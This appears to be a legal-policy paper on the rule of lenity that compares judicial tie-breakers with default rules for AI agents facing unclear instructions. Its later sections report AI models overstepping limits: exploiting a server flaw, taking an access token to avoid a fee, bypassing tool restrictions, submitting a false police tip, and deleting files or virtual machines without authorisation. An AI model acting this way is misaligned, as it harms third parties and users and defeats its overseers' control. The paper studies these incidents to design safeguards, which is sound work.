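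Krishnakumar, Johnson and Farnsworth all counted Supreme Court cases, so their figures don't cover the Courts of Appeals or state courts. There is better evidence that, in general, lower courts interpret statutes differently from the Supreme Court. *Statutory Interpretation and the Rest of the Iceberg* (Bruhl 2018) compared the Supreme Court with the lower federal courts, especially the District Courts, and found that some interpretive tools were far more common in the Supreme Court and others far more common in the lower courts. The differences remained after Bruhl allowed for the Supreme Court's choice of cases. A count of Supreme Court opinions is therefore a poor guide to how often other judges use a tool, and it could either overstate or understate their use of lenity.

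Johnson, drawing on Bruhl's research, says that lower courts use fewer interpretive tools and avoid the most complicated ones. They have less time for each case, and the Courts of Appeals decide 79 per cent of theirs without oral argument. Using fewer tools could lead courts to apply lenity more often, because they should have more doubt left when they reach the rule. It could also have the opposite effect, if a judge opens a dictionary, finds a broad definition and declares the statute clear.

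In *Yates*, the case about the fisherman, the District Court decided in a one-page order that a fish was a "tangible object". The Court of Appeals agreed in one paragraph, using a dictionary. It found the words unambiguous, which ruled out lenity. The Supreme Court justices then wrote about 40 pages on the same question. But *Yates* may not be typical of lower-court cases, because the Supreme Court chose to hear it and then reversed. If the lower courts had applied lenity and ruled for the fisherman, the justices would have had less reason to step in.

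The selection effect also partly favours lenity. The Supreme Court looks for questions that have divided other courts, and a tie-breaker should matter more often in those cases than in easy ones. Because the Courts of Appeals have used both the strict and the easier test for lenity, judges should disagree fairly often about whether the rule applies, and some of those disagreements should reach the justices. If lenity decides many cases in other courts, they are probably cases where the judges agreed that the statute was ambiguous and the government did not think the loss worth appealing.

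Deportation law gives little sign that lenity succeeds in ways that counts of opinions miss. It has had its own version of lenity since 1947, also meant as a tie-breaker. In *Interring the Immigration Rule of Lenity*, Glen calls that rule's existence "more ephemeral than real".

### Drafters, prosecutors and police

Lenity could also work without any litigation. If Congress expected courts to read unclear criminal laws narrowly, it might write clearer ones. Prosecutors who expected to lose a doubtful case might never bring it. Lenity would then seldom appear in opinions because it had already prevented the disputes.

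For evidence about Congress, Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, interviewed 137 congressional staff members who helped draft legislation, nearly all of them lawyers, over five months in 2011 and 2012. They chose staff because elected members rarely write the text. The staff were split about evenly by party and chamber, and worked for 26 committees and the professional drafting offices. Everyone answered the same 171 questions and could add explanations.

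The survey found four kinds of canon:

- Feedback canons are ones that drafters know and take into account. A majority knew the presumption that federal law does not displace state law, for example, and said that it affected how they wrote.
- Approximation canons match how drafters work, even though the drafters don't know them as legal rules. *Noscitur a sociis* is one.
- Drafters know about rejected canons but ignore them for practical or political reasons. They repeat themselves to satisfy interest groups, for instance, although courts assume that every word adds something.
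- Disconnected canons are unfamiliar to drafters and have no part in their work.

Gluck and Bressman put lenity in the last group, along with clear-statement rules. The drafters generally did not know lenity by name. They were also unfamiliar with the rule of constitutional avoidance, but Gluck and Bressman classed it as an approximation canon, presumably because drafters try to write constitutional laws.

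These answers weaken Scalia's defence of lenity as a convention so old that Congress legislates with it in mind. They also make it doubtful that lenity has been improving federal criminal laws. The survey could have found such an effect, since it found one for other canons. But it relied on what staff members said about their own work, and many of them, spread across 26 committees, probably seldom wrote criminal laws. Congress can also react to a particular defeat without knowing the canon behind it, as it did when it defined "proceeds" after *Santos*.

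The survey also doesn't show what drafters would do if the rule were stronger. Kahan, the law professor whom Kavanaugh quoted in *Wooden*, argued that strict construction would discipline Congress by leaving it to define crimes without help from judges. Johnson agrees and thinks the Court's present approach has the opposite effect, because a narrow reading that rests only on the words of one statute gives Congress no warning about vague criminal laws in general. He admits that some of the effects he describes may be small, and his study doesn't measure them.

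His argument about prosecutors is similar. They can threaten a defendant with a serious charge based on a broad reading of a statute, then drop it in return for a guilty plea to a lesser charge. No court ever rules on the broad reading, because federal defendants have little chance to challenge a statute's scope before trial. Even a count of opinions from every court in the country would miss these bargains.

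A decade before *Van Buren*, some prosecutors argued that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was broad enough to cover anyone who broke a website's terms of service. Lenity did not deter those prosecutions, but we can't tell from them how many others it deterred, because prosecutors usually leave no public record of why they decided not to bring a case.

Johnson also thinks lenity's weakness hurts defendants with busy lawyers. A lawyer can add a lenity argument to a brief in an hour or so, while a detailed analysis of a statute's structure and history takes much longer. Public defenders and other appointed lawyers represented about 77 per cent of federal defendants between 2015 and 2018. If these lawyers know that lenity rarely works, they may spend their time on plea negotiations instead. Johnson cites no measurement of how they would divide their time under a stronger rule.

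A stronger rule of lenity might also constrain the police. In *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), an officer stopped a car with one broken brake light and found cocaine. State law may have required only one working light, but the Supreme Court upheld the stop because the officer's mistake about the law was reasonable. Johnson argues that if courts always read unclear penal laws narrowly, a broad reading like the officer's would no longer be reasonable. He cites a study of more than 270 later cases about such mistakes, which found that courts excused the police 67 per cent of the time. That figure shows how much freedom officers have, but not how much they would lose under a stronger rule of lenity.

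Most of these arguments also depend on lower courts following the Supreme Court's methods. Bruhl (2020) finds that precedent about how to interpret statutes is most prominent in the lower courts, which supports Johnson. But Bruhl's earlier study found that although courts at every level had turned towards textualist tools over 40 years, the change was weaker the lower the court. A stronger rule of lenity might likewise have less effect in lower courts.

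Johnson's account gives little support to the idea that lenity is rare in opinions because it already restrains prosecutors and police. He describes what happens when the Court declines to rely on the rule. If he is right, prosecutors and police now have little reason to fear it, so its effects outside the courtroom are probably small too.

### Canons on opposite sides

Llewellyn complained that every canon had an opposing canon. In *Dueling Canons* (2015), Krishnakumar looked for a related problem on the Roberts Court, cases in which the majority and the dissent used the same tool to support opposite results. The justices did this often with the meaning of the text, but at low and almost identical rates with legislative history, purpose, intent, dictionaries, language canons and the whole-act rule. They also did it more often with precedent and practical consequences than with most traditional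 canons.

So Llewellyn's complaint seems overstated for most canons, at least as a description of what the justices write. But the study gives textualists little support, because the tools they prefer were at least as easy to use on both sides as the ones they distrust. The canons also seemed unable to make justices vote against their ideology.

Opposing opinions can rarely both invoke lenity, because it almost always favours the defendant. One side could invoke lenity and the other a different substantive canon, but that was also rare. In her 2017 study, Krishnakumar found 87 opinions that invoked a substantive canon, spread over 77 cases, so at most ten cases had more than one such opinion. In two of them, *Santos* and *Dean*, the two opinions that invoked lenity were on the same side. That leaves at most eight cases, out of the 158 in which the justices divided, where both sides could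 have invoked a substantive canon.

Conflict between other canons ought to make courts more likely to apply lenity, because it creates the ties that lenity is supposed to break. In *Lockhart*, a longer sentence applied to people with an earlier conviction for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". The justices disagreed about whether the last five words limited all three offences or only the third, and each side had a language canon to support it. Sotomayor, writing for the majority, said that "multiple, divergent principles" of interpretation did not automatically trigger lenity, and she used the context to choose between them.

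When canons offset each other, a count of opinions can miss their effect. Suppose the text slightly favours the government. One canon favours the defendant strongly enough to reverse that, but a second canon favours the government and cancels the first. The government wins, and the opinion may cite only the text. Without the second canon, the defendant would have won, so that canon changed the outcome even if the opinion never mentions it.

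### How to measure the effect directly

Some evidence may already be in the papers that retired justices often leave to archives, which can include drafts and letters between colleagues. Researchers could compare the drafts with the final opinions and count how often an author took lenity out to keep a vote. They would learn more about the justices' reasons, but they would still have to guess how a justice would have voted without the rule.

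A change in the rule would provide a better test. If the Supreme Court chose between the strict and the easier standard for lenity, for example, researchers could see whether lower courts began to rule for more defendants. *Communicating the Canons* (Bruhl 2015) examines how lower courts react when the Supreme Court changes its interpretive rules and could serve as a model for this work.

Legislatures also change the rule of lenity. The Heritage Foundation reports that in June 2015 Texas passed a law on how to read criminal statutes. A study could compare Texas decisions before and after the change with decisions from states that kept their old rules. If narrow readings became more common only in Texas, the new law would be a likely cause.

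That comparison could still mislead. Texas prosecutors might respond to the law by dropping their weakest cases. Courts would see fewer doubtful charges, so the share of narrow readings might stay the same or even fall even if the law was working. A good study would therefore count charges and guilty pleas as well as decisions. Legislators may also adopt such a law because opinion in the state is already turning against harsh punishment, and that shift could affect judges too.

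Wilson argues in *The Law of Lenity* (2021) that Congress should write lenity into federal law. That would affect every federal court at once, leaving researchers no unaffected federal courts for comparison. They could instead compare criminal statutes with civil ones, which the same judges would still read in the old way.

An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give judges the same facts and the same unclear criminal statute, and tell a random half that the state had abolished lenity. If 60 per cent of the judges with lenity chose the narrow reading and 50 per cent of the others did, the rule would have changed about one outcome in ten. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of that size, the researchers would need about 390 judges in each group if each judge read one case. They could use fewer judges if each read several cases, but a small experiment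 would probably detect only a large effect.

The setting would also be artificial, because a judge in an experiment decides alone, without hearing from lawyers or having to win other judges' votes.

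## Default rules for AI systems facing unclear instructions

Researchers can measure the effect of a default rule on an AI model directly by running the model on the same tasks with and without the rule. They can't test lenity this way, because a judge can't decide the same case twice. Developers have already written default rules for their models, but these rules have no effect when a model doesn't detect that an instruction is unclear.

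### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two of the largest AI developers publish long documents about how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is addressed mainly to Claude, the company's family of models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out a chain of command for deciding whose instructions a model follows.

Both companies want the model to start by working out what the person most plausibly means from the words and context, much as a judge does ordinary interpretation before turning to a canon. Several more specific defaults handle any remaining doubt, and they resemble the three strengths of legal canon.

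| Models | Situation | Default | Closest legal type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | A business's instructions conflict, and one is more cautious | Follow the cautious one | Tie-breaker |
| Claude | Someone asks the model to relax its usual behaviour | Apply more scrutiny than to a request for more care | Presumption |
| Claude | The model is working alone and is about to do something destructive | Lean towards pausing for confirmation | Presumption |
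| OpenAI's | A request is unclear | Make a reasonable attempt and state any assumptions, but ask more readily if a mistake would be costly | Presumption |
| OpenAI's | A web page or file contains instructions | Treat them as information unless someone with authority has delegated it | Clear-statement rule |
| OpenAI's | A task would take the model beyond the agreed scope | Get approval first | Clear-statement rule |

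The labels are approximate. The rule about conflicting instructions is a tie-breaker if Claude first tries hard to reconcile them, but closer to a presumption if Claude picks the cautious instruction as soon as it sees a conflict. OpenAI's rule for unclear requests favours going ahead, so when little is at stake it has the opposite effect from most of the other rules.

The constitution also absolutely prohibits Claude from doing a few things, such as giving serious help to someone making biological weapons. Anthropic wants these prohibitions to apply only in flagrant cases, when Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks that quite likely. In doubtful cases, Claude should use its general judgement. This is a little like lenity because the strictest rules apply narrowly, though Claude may still refuse for other reasons.

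The preamble to OpenAI's Model Spec describes the company's goals, including benefiting humanity. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the preamble is "not meant to be a direct instruction to the model", but it still matters when it is unclear how the rest of the Spec applies. Courts often use a statute's stated purpose in the same way.

These documents describe intended behaviour, so they can't show how often a default takes effect. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

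### "Clear out the old files on the shared drive"

Suppose an AI agent can move and delete files, and an office manager tells it to "clear out the old files." "Clear out" is ambiguous because it could mean deleting the files or archiving them. "Old" is vague. It might mean files untouched for a year or for five, or drafts replaced by a newer version. The manager also hasn't said whether to include colleagues' files.

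The agent can resolve some of this by looking around. It might find an "Archive" folder where the manager moved last year's files, or a company policy on how long to keep invoices. Evidence like this can settle the question before any default applies, as a statute's structure and precedent often do before a court reaches lenity.

If doubt remains, the agent has to compare how much trouble each mistake would cause. Suppose wrongly deleting the files would cause 100 units of trouble, archiving files that the manager wanted deleted would cause 2, and asking a question would cause 1. If the agent is 70 per cent confident that the manager wants deletion, the expected trouble is 30 units for deleting (30 per cent of 100) and 1.4 for archiving (70 per cent of 2).

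| Confidence that the manager wants deletion | Cost of deleting | Cost of archiving | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 60 | 0.8 | 1 | Archive |
| 70% | 30 | 1.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1 | Delete |

With these values, the agent should delete without asking only if it is more than 99 per cent confident. If the manager is asleep and can't answer, the threshold for deleting instead of archiving is about 98 per cent. If the drive has a recycle bin, so that the loss from a wrong deletion is only 5, the agent can delete without asking if it is more than 80 per cent confident.

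A fixed default handles the same doubt more crudely. If the agent is 70 per cent confident that the manager wants the files deleted, a tie-breaker in favour of keeping them would not apply, because there is no tie, and the agent would delete them. A presumption against deletion might be strong enough to stop it. Under a clear-statement rule, the agent would delete the files only if the manager had plainly said "delete".

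All of this assumes that the agent notices the instruction is unclear. It might read "clear out", think only of deletion, and start work. It would then never apply a rule that begins "if the instruction is unclear", however strong the rule is. Overconfidence causes a similar problem. If the agent is 99.5 per cent confident that the user meant deletion when the evidence supports only 70, it will delete the files because it calculates an expected loss of 0.5, when the real expected loss is 30.

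A rule triggered by the action, such as "Confirm before permanently deleting other people's files", avoids part of this problem because it applies even if the agent thinks the instruction is clear. The agent still has to recognise that the deletion is permanent and that the files belong to other people, but it can often check those facts on the drive, which is easier than checking whether it has overlooked a second meaning in the instruction.

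### Anthropic's October 2026 report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of case in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers did not intend. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on other organisations' servers, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shortening services to get around limits in its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

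The best-known case involves a gap in the instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and making destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions". On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the police tip form, claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

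The instructions list five forbidden things and leave out forms, so a judge could argue that their author may have meant to allow forms. A judge could also argue that a false lead in a murder inquiry counts as "destructive". Reading the prohibition narrowly, as a court applying lenity would, makes the submission easier to excuse. But there is little sign that Claude weighed these readings. Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for the task and was not trying to mislead anyone.

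Ambiguity explains much less in the other cases that Bot Mutiny describes. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool it needed that was hosted by a university, it found a script on the university's server that would return any file. It used the script to copy the script's own code, then used a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. Claude Mythos 5, helping a researcher with a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee. A more precise request for the statistics would not have made the fee any clearer.

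Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Training may encourage this. Park explains in a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), that a model rewarded during training for finding loopholes can learn to try them elsewhere.

Unclear instructions contributed to some of the failures but were probably not the main cause of most. Park reports that Anthropic takes a similar view. The company thinks it might have avoided some cases by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. It therefore relies on several layers of protection, including training and automated filters.

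A better tie-breaker would have done little to help the university or the state agency, because the goal was clear and the model went too far to reach it. A clear-statement rule against bypassing access controls without explicit permission would have covered both cases. Anthropic had already written something close to this rule in its January constitution, where it says that it is much better for Claude to report that it can't do a task as specified than to get around a safeguard. That instruction didn't stop Claude Mythos 5 from avoiding the fee.

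The instruction may still have prevented many similar actions. Nobody can tell from the published cases, because Anthropic doesn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs went wrong (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, so a workaround that appeared once in 1,000 runs could look the same in the report as one that appeared in every third run.

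Anthropic has also built a tool to block such actions. In tests, the tool stopped every case described, which is good evidence that it would have changed those outcomes. But because these were known failures, the tests don't show how many new kinds of workaround the tool would miss or how much legitimate work it would interrupt. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

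### How far models disagree about the same rule

Models also differ in how they interpret their written rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 playing an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Under the first law, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during an outbreak of a deadly virus. The model shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety, but later released them on the grounds that further confinement would do more harm than good. It had interpreted "harm" broadly enough to justify locking people in, without any instruction to do so.

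To see how common such disagreement is, He and colleagues took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and rewrote them as plain requirements. They then had five openly available models, made by Alibaba, Meta and Google, judge whether real conversations between people and a chatbot complied with the rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, that happened in more than 85 per cent.

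These figures overstate how divided the models were, because a conversation counts as split even if only one of the five models gives a different answer. If each model independently gave the more common answer 87 per cent of the time, the five would still split in about half of the conversations. To split in 85 per cent of them, each model would have to give the more common answer only about 68 per cent of the time, which is serious disagreement. The Supreme Court justices divided in 53 per cent of the cases in Krishnakumar's main study, but the justices choose hard cases, while He and colleagues drew their conversations at random from ordinary chats.

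Part of the disagreement comes from the rules. Even a judge would have trouble saying whether an answer about a recipe indicates "a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The five models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best current ones. Stronger models might agree more often, but they would still have to guess what such a rule requires.

This disagreement can affect training. In Anthropic's original Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers in light of a randomly chosen principle. A model then judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use those judgements to train the final model. If the judging model always reads "harm" broadly, the final model will tend to learn behaviour that fits the broad reading. It may later follow that reading without identifying the rule as unclear, so no default for unclear rules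 would apply.

### Testing twelve canons on the same conversations

He and colleagues then tested whether instructions based on legal canons would make the models more consistent. They chose the five rules that had caused the most disagreement in a sample of 1,000 conversations. For each rule, the five models judged 5,000 conversations under 13 conditions. In one condition, the models received no guidance on interpretation. In each of the other 12, the researchers told them to use a particular strategy. Two strategies were general approaches, "Narrow", based on textualism, and "Broad", based on purposivism. The other ten came from more specific canons. If every model judged every combination once, the experiment produced about 1.6 million verdicts.

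They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all the models agree and rises as the verdicts become more evenly split:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of verdicts that came out as *y*. With five yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.72 and a three-to-two split has 0.97.

The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no guidance. Many canons reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

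The choice of rules probably exaggerates the benefit of adding a canon. The experiment used the five rules on which the models disagreed most without guidance, so almost any change to the prompt might have reduced the disagreement. Replacing the canon with neutral text of the same length, or repeating the test on five randomly chosen rules, could check this.

Limiting the allowed strategies can increase entropy, although He et al. argue that it can't because there are fewer to choose from. If 11 of 12 strategies lead to "yes" and one to "no", the entropy is 0.41. If a developer then allows only two strategies, one from each side, it rises to 1. A developer who wants consistency therefore has to choose strategies that agree with each other, not just allow fewer of them. The experiment is consistent with this, since some canons did not reliably reduce disagreement.

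Reducing disagreement is also different from having a counterfactual effect, which means changing the outcome. Suppose three of five models classify an answer as compliant without a canon, and only two do with it. The majority verdict changes, but the entropy stays the same. If the canon instead makes a three-to-two vote unanimous for the same side, the entropy falls to zero, but the majority verdict doesn't change.

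Another part of the study comes closer to measuring changed outcomes. For all 56 rules, He and colleagues took the conversations in which a model gave opposite verdicts under the Narrow and Broad instructions and checked which verdict matched the one it gave without guidance. Where the unguided verdict matched Broad, telling the model to read narrowly changed the verdict. All five models leaned towards Broad overall, so the narrow-reading instruction must have changed more than half of these verdicts on average.

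That effect is large compared with anything in the record of lenity, but it applies only to conversations in which the choice of reading mattered. Telling a model to read every rule narrowly is also stronger than a tie-breaker, which would apply only in close cases. A narrow reading of a prohibition gives the model more freedom, but a narrow reading of a duty to "support life, liberty, and personal security" could make the duty harder to satisfy, because fewer answers would count as support.

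The study's other approach was to rewrite the rules. One model judged conversations under each of the 12 strategies, simulating 12 different readers, and a second program revised the wording to make the verdicts agree more often. This also made judgements more consistent. Congress did something similar when it defined "proceeds" after *Santos*. Rewriting removes only the ambiguities that the test conversations reveal, so a model would still need a default for the rest.

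### How to test a default on an agent

The models in that study judged finished conversations. An agent with access to a shared drive can delete files, so a test of its defaults should record what it does as well as what it says. Researchers could build 100 practice drives and write an unclear instruction for each. They would run the agent 20 times on each drive with the default rule in its instructions and 20 times without it, restoring the files after every run.

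Repeated runs matter because a model can act differently each time. If the agent permanently deleted files in 60 per cent of the runs without the rule and 45 per cent of the runs with it, the rule would have prevented about 15 deletions in every 100 runs. With 2,000 runs in each condition, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The rule could still have prevented deletions on most drives but caused them on a few, so the researchers should also compare the results drive by drive.

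They would also need some drives with clear instructions. An agent that asks for confirmation every time will never delete the wrong files, but it will annoy its users, who may start approving its requests without reading them.

A third condition could show why a default rule has little effect. The researchers would keep the rule but also tell the agent that the instruction has more than one plausible meaning. Suppose the rule changes 10 per cent of outcomes without this hint and 50 per cent with it. Then the rule works fairly well when the agent notices the ambiguity, and the main problem is that the agent usually doesn't notice it. A stricter rule would not fix that, but training the agent to look for other readings might.

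This design works for rules that a developer puts in the prompt. It is harder to test a rule that a model learned in training, as Claude learns its constitution, because deleting the sentence from the prompt doesn't remove the rule from the model. The developer would have to train two versions of the model that differ only in that rule. That would be very expensive for the largest models, but the developer could try it first on small ones.

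## Whether a tie-breaker that rarely decides is a good model for AI

Before testing a default, a developer has to decide how much doubt should trigger it and which mistake it should guard against. The Supreme Court applies lenity last and only when there is serious doubt, so an AI agent with a similar rule would handle most instructions as usual. That is good enough when the two possible mistakes are about equally harmful. When an agent can destroy data, though, one mistake is often much worse than the other, and in those cases the agent needs a default that applies much sooner.

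### The case for a rule that seldom applies

He and colleagues argue that legal systems never remove ambiguity but limit how judges may resolve it, and that AI developers could do the same by telling models which canons to use. Their argument covers canons in general, so a defense of lenity in particular has to rest on the evidence about courts and agents.

In *How Clear is “Clear”?* (2023), law professor Ryan Doerfler calls lenity a "decision rule". Judges use such a rule to decide a case when they can't determine what the statute means, not to help them find its meaning. The theory is that one kind of mistake is safer than the other. Doerfler would evaluate the rule by asking whether one mistake does more harm, and how much more. A rule can pass that test even if judges hardly ever need it.

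Some rare mistakes by AI agents do serious damage. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that the OpenAI model wiped users' entire home directories in "a handful" of cases while trying to change a setting for temporary files. Two developers said they had permanently lost files. These were slips in carrying out a command, so a rule about unclear instructions would not have prevented them. But a handful of cases led OpenAI to add safeguards.

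A rule that applies only as a last resort also interferes less with routine work. If a manager asks for meeting notes in a table, the agent can work out what that means and write them. A stronger default might lead it to ask first which columns the manager wants.

The number of actions that AI agents take is another reason not to dismiss a rare rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, single actions such as running a command or sending a message, and about 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Suppose a company's agents make 100 million tool calls a day, the same share (800,000) are irreversible, and one in 1,000 of those depends on an instruction with two equally likely readings. There would then be 800 ties a day. Without a default, the agents might pick the broader reading in half of them, so a tie-breaker in favour of the narrow reading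 would change 400 outcomes a day. That is one tool call in 250,000, which would look negligible in a count like Krishnakumar's.

Because the readings are equally likely, about 200 of those changes would prevent a mistake and the other 200 would stop something the user wanted. If a wrong irreversible action causes 100 units of trouble and a wrong omission causes 2, the rule prevents 20,000 units a day and causes 400. The net benefit comes entirely from the difference between 100 and 2, so if both mistakes caused 2 units, it would be zero.

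### How an agent can reason past the rule

The most serious objection is that an agent may never reach a rule that comes last. Supreme Court justices nearly always find a best reading first, and AI agents can do the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model sometimes interpreted coding instructions "too permissively", treating actions as allowed unless someone had explicitly and unambiguously prohibited them. In one case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model couldn't find their names in one part of the system, it chose three other machines without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. It later acknowledged that some work may have been lost. A tie-breaker could have helped only if the model had treated the missing names as a reason for doubt.

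Doerfler answers a similar objection about judges, which is that a judge who likes a result can simply call the text "clear". He replies that the same judge could just as easily call an unlikely reading "more likely than not", so abolishing rules about clarity would only shift the argument to which reading is more likely. That is a good reply to someone who wants no such rules, but it is less useful for choosing how demanding a rule should be, because a higher threshold gives some protection against honest overconfidence. If an agent is 90 per cent confident when the evidence supports only 70, a rule that requires 98 per cent confidence will stop it and a tie-breaker won't, though neither will stop an agent that is wrongly certain.

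Users also can't rely on a rule if they don't know when it will apply. An article on SCOTUSblog describes lenity as "in disarray", and defendants can't be sure which standard of ambiguity a court will use. AI agents can be just as hard to predict. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents unclear instructions for 69 kinds of task in running software systems. One model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked a clarifying question in 31.8 per cent of runs inside OpenAI's coding program but only 10.5 per cent inside another program, OpenCode. A user who switched programs would have no obvious reason to expect this difference.

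This objection is weaker for AI than for courts, because a developer can test a model repeatedly to find the inconsistencies and correct at least some of them before releasing it.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each mistake

The cost of the two mistakes determines how confident an agent should be before it acts on the broader reading. Let *p* be the probability that the broad reading is right. Wrongly acting on the broad reading costs *L*, and wrongly acting on the narrow one costs *B*. The expected cost of the broad reading is then (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected cost of the narrow one is *pB*. The broad reading is worth acting on only if

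(1 − *p*)*L* < *pB*, which means *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

In the earlier model of the Court, judges chose the threshold *t*. Here it follows from the costs, and only their ratio matters.

| Cost of wrongly acting on the broad reading, compared with the narrow one | Confidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The same | 50% |
| 1.2 times as high | 55% |
| 9 times as high | 90% |
| 50 times as high | 98% |

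A pure tie-breaker therefore suits only cases where the two possible mistakes are equally bad. In a true tie between such mistakes, it makes the agent more predictable but doesn't reduce harm on average. When one mistake is nine times as bad as the other, the agent needs something closer to a clear-statement rule.

Under the same formula, a 55 per cent threshold for lenity makes sense only if wrongly punishing someone is about 1.2 times as bad as wrongly letting someone go. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would put the threshold at 10/11, or about 91 per cent. He was writing about proof of guilt, but a judge who applied his ratio to unclear laws would want a rule much closer to Gorsuch's than to Kavanaugh's.

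Courts may already adjust their standards somewhat to the stakes. In *High-Stakes Interpretation*, Doerfler (2018) observes that judges find words "less than clear" in high-stakes cases that they would otherwise call unambiguous. He argues that they may be reasoning properly, because it is harder to *know* what a text means when more depends on being right, though the usual explanation is that they are looking for a way around a result they dislike.

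AI researchers use the same arithmetic to decide when a model should answer a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling models to answer only if they are more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9, which matches the nine-to-one row above. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

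A model also has to be able to follow such a threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports the first success in training a single language model to adjust to whatever confidence target the user puts in the prompt. The model chose between answering a question and abstaining, so the method may not work as well for an agent deciding whether to delete a file.

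### Deleting and archiving on the shared drive

In the shared-drive example, a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 100 and wrongly archiving as a loss of 2. With these values, the formula gives the 98 per cent threshold for an agent that can't ask.

Archiving needs much less confidence than deleting. Suppose the agent has decided to archive the manager's own files but isn't sure whether the instruction covers a colleague's folder. If it wrongly archives the folder, someone has to find it and move it back, a harm of perhaps 3. If it wrongly leaves the folder alone, the manager has to ask again, a harm of perhaps 2. The threshold is 3/5, or 60 per cent, only a little above the 50 per cent of a tie-breaker. The instruction to "clear out the old files" therefore calls for a weak default against archiving and a strong one against deleting.

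To compare the rules over many cases, suppose agents in many offices receive this instruction and can't ask what it means. Their confidence that the manager wants deletion is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, and it is accurate: agents who are 70 per cent confident are right 70 per cent of the time. The table gives the average trouble per instruction both when deletion is permanent and when the drive has a recycle bin, which reduces the trouble from a wrong deletion to 5.

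| The agent deletes the files if its confidence is | Permanent deletion | With a recycle bin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 50% (no default) | 12.75 | 0.88 |
| Above 55% (tie-breaker) | 10.43 | 0.81 |
| Above 71% | 4.59 | 0.71 |
| Above 98% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Never high enough | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When deletion is permanent, the tie-breaker provides only about a fifth of the benefit of the best threshold. Most of the avoidable trouble comes from agents that are between 55 and 98 per cent confident, which the tie-breaker doesn't affect. When deleted items go to a recycle bin, the best threshold is 71 per cent, and the choice of rule matters far less.

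These results depend on the even spread. If the agents were nearly always close to certain, every threshold in the table would give similar results, and a tie-breaker would be about as good as anything else.

### Asking instead of choosing

A court has to rule for one side, but an agent can often ask the person who gave the instruction. If the burden of asking is *C*, asking is the best choice whenever *C* is less than both (1 − *p*)*L* and *pB*. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar idea into a model of human conversation. In the model, people become more likely to ask as their "expected regret" rises, meaning how much they expect to lose by acting now instead of with full information.

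In one of their experiments, 120 people imagined receiving a request and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to act or to ask. A typical request was to get a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Ratings for asking were about 20 points higher when the request had two possible meanings than when it had one, but a third possible meaning made no clear difference. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, ratings for asking rose by about 4.5 points. Both increases were in the direction the formula predicts, but the second was surprisingly small, perhaps partly because people were only imagining the consequences.

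The agents that Ji and colleagues tested responded even less to how much harm a mistake could do. The researchers gave them the same operation in a contained setting and in a shared or live system where a mistake would be hard to undo. The agents acted in 65.5 per cent of runs in the first setting and 64.0 per cent in the second. They asked more questions when the target was unclear, probably because "which branch do you mean?" is an easy question to form. A dangerous setting doesn't suggest such a specific question. These models were fairly small or are now well behind the best, but the result suggests that a developer can't assume an agent will raise its own threshold for acting when the stakes rise.

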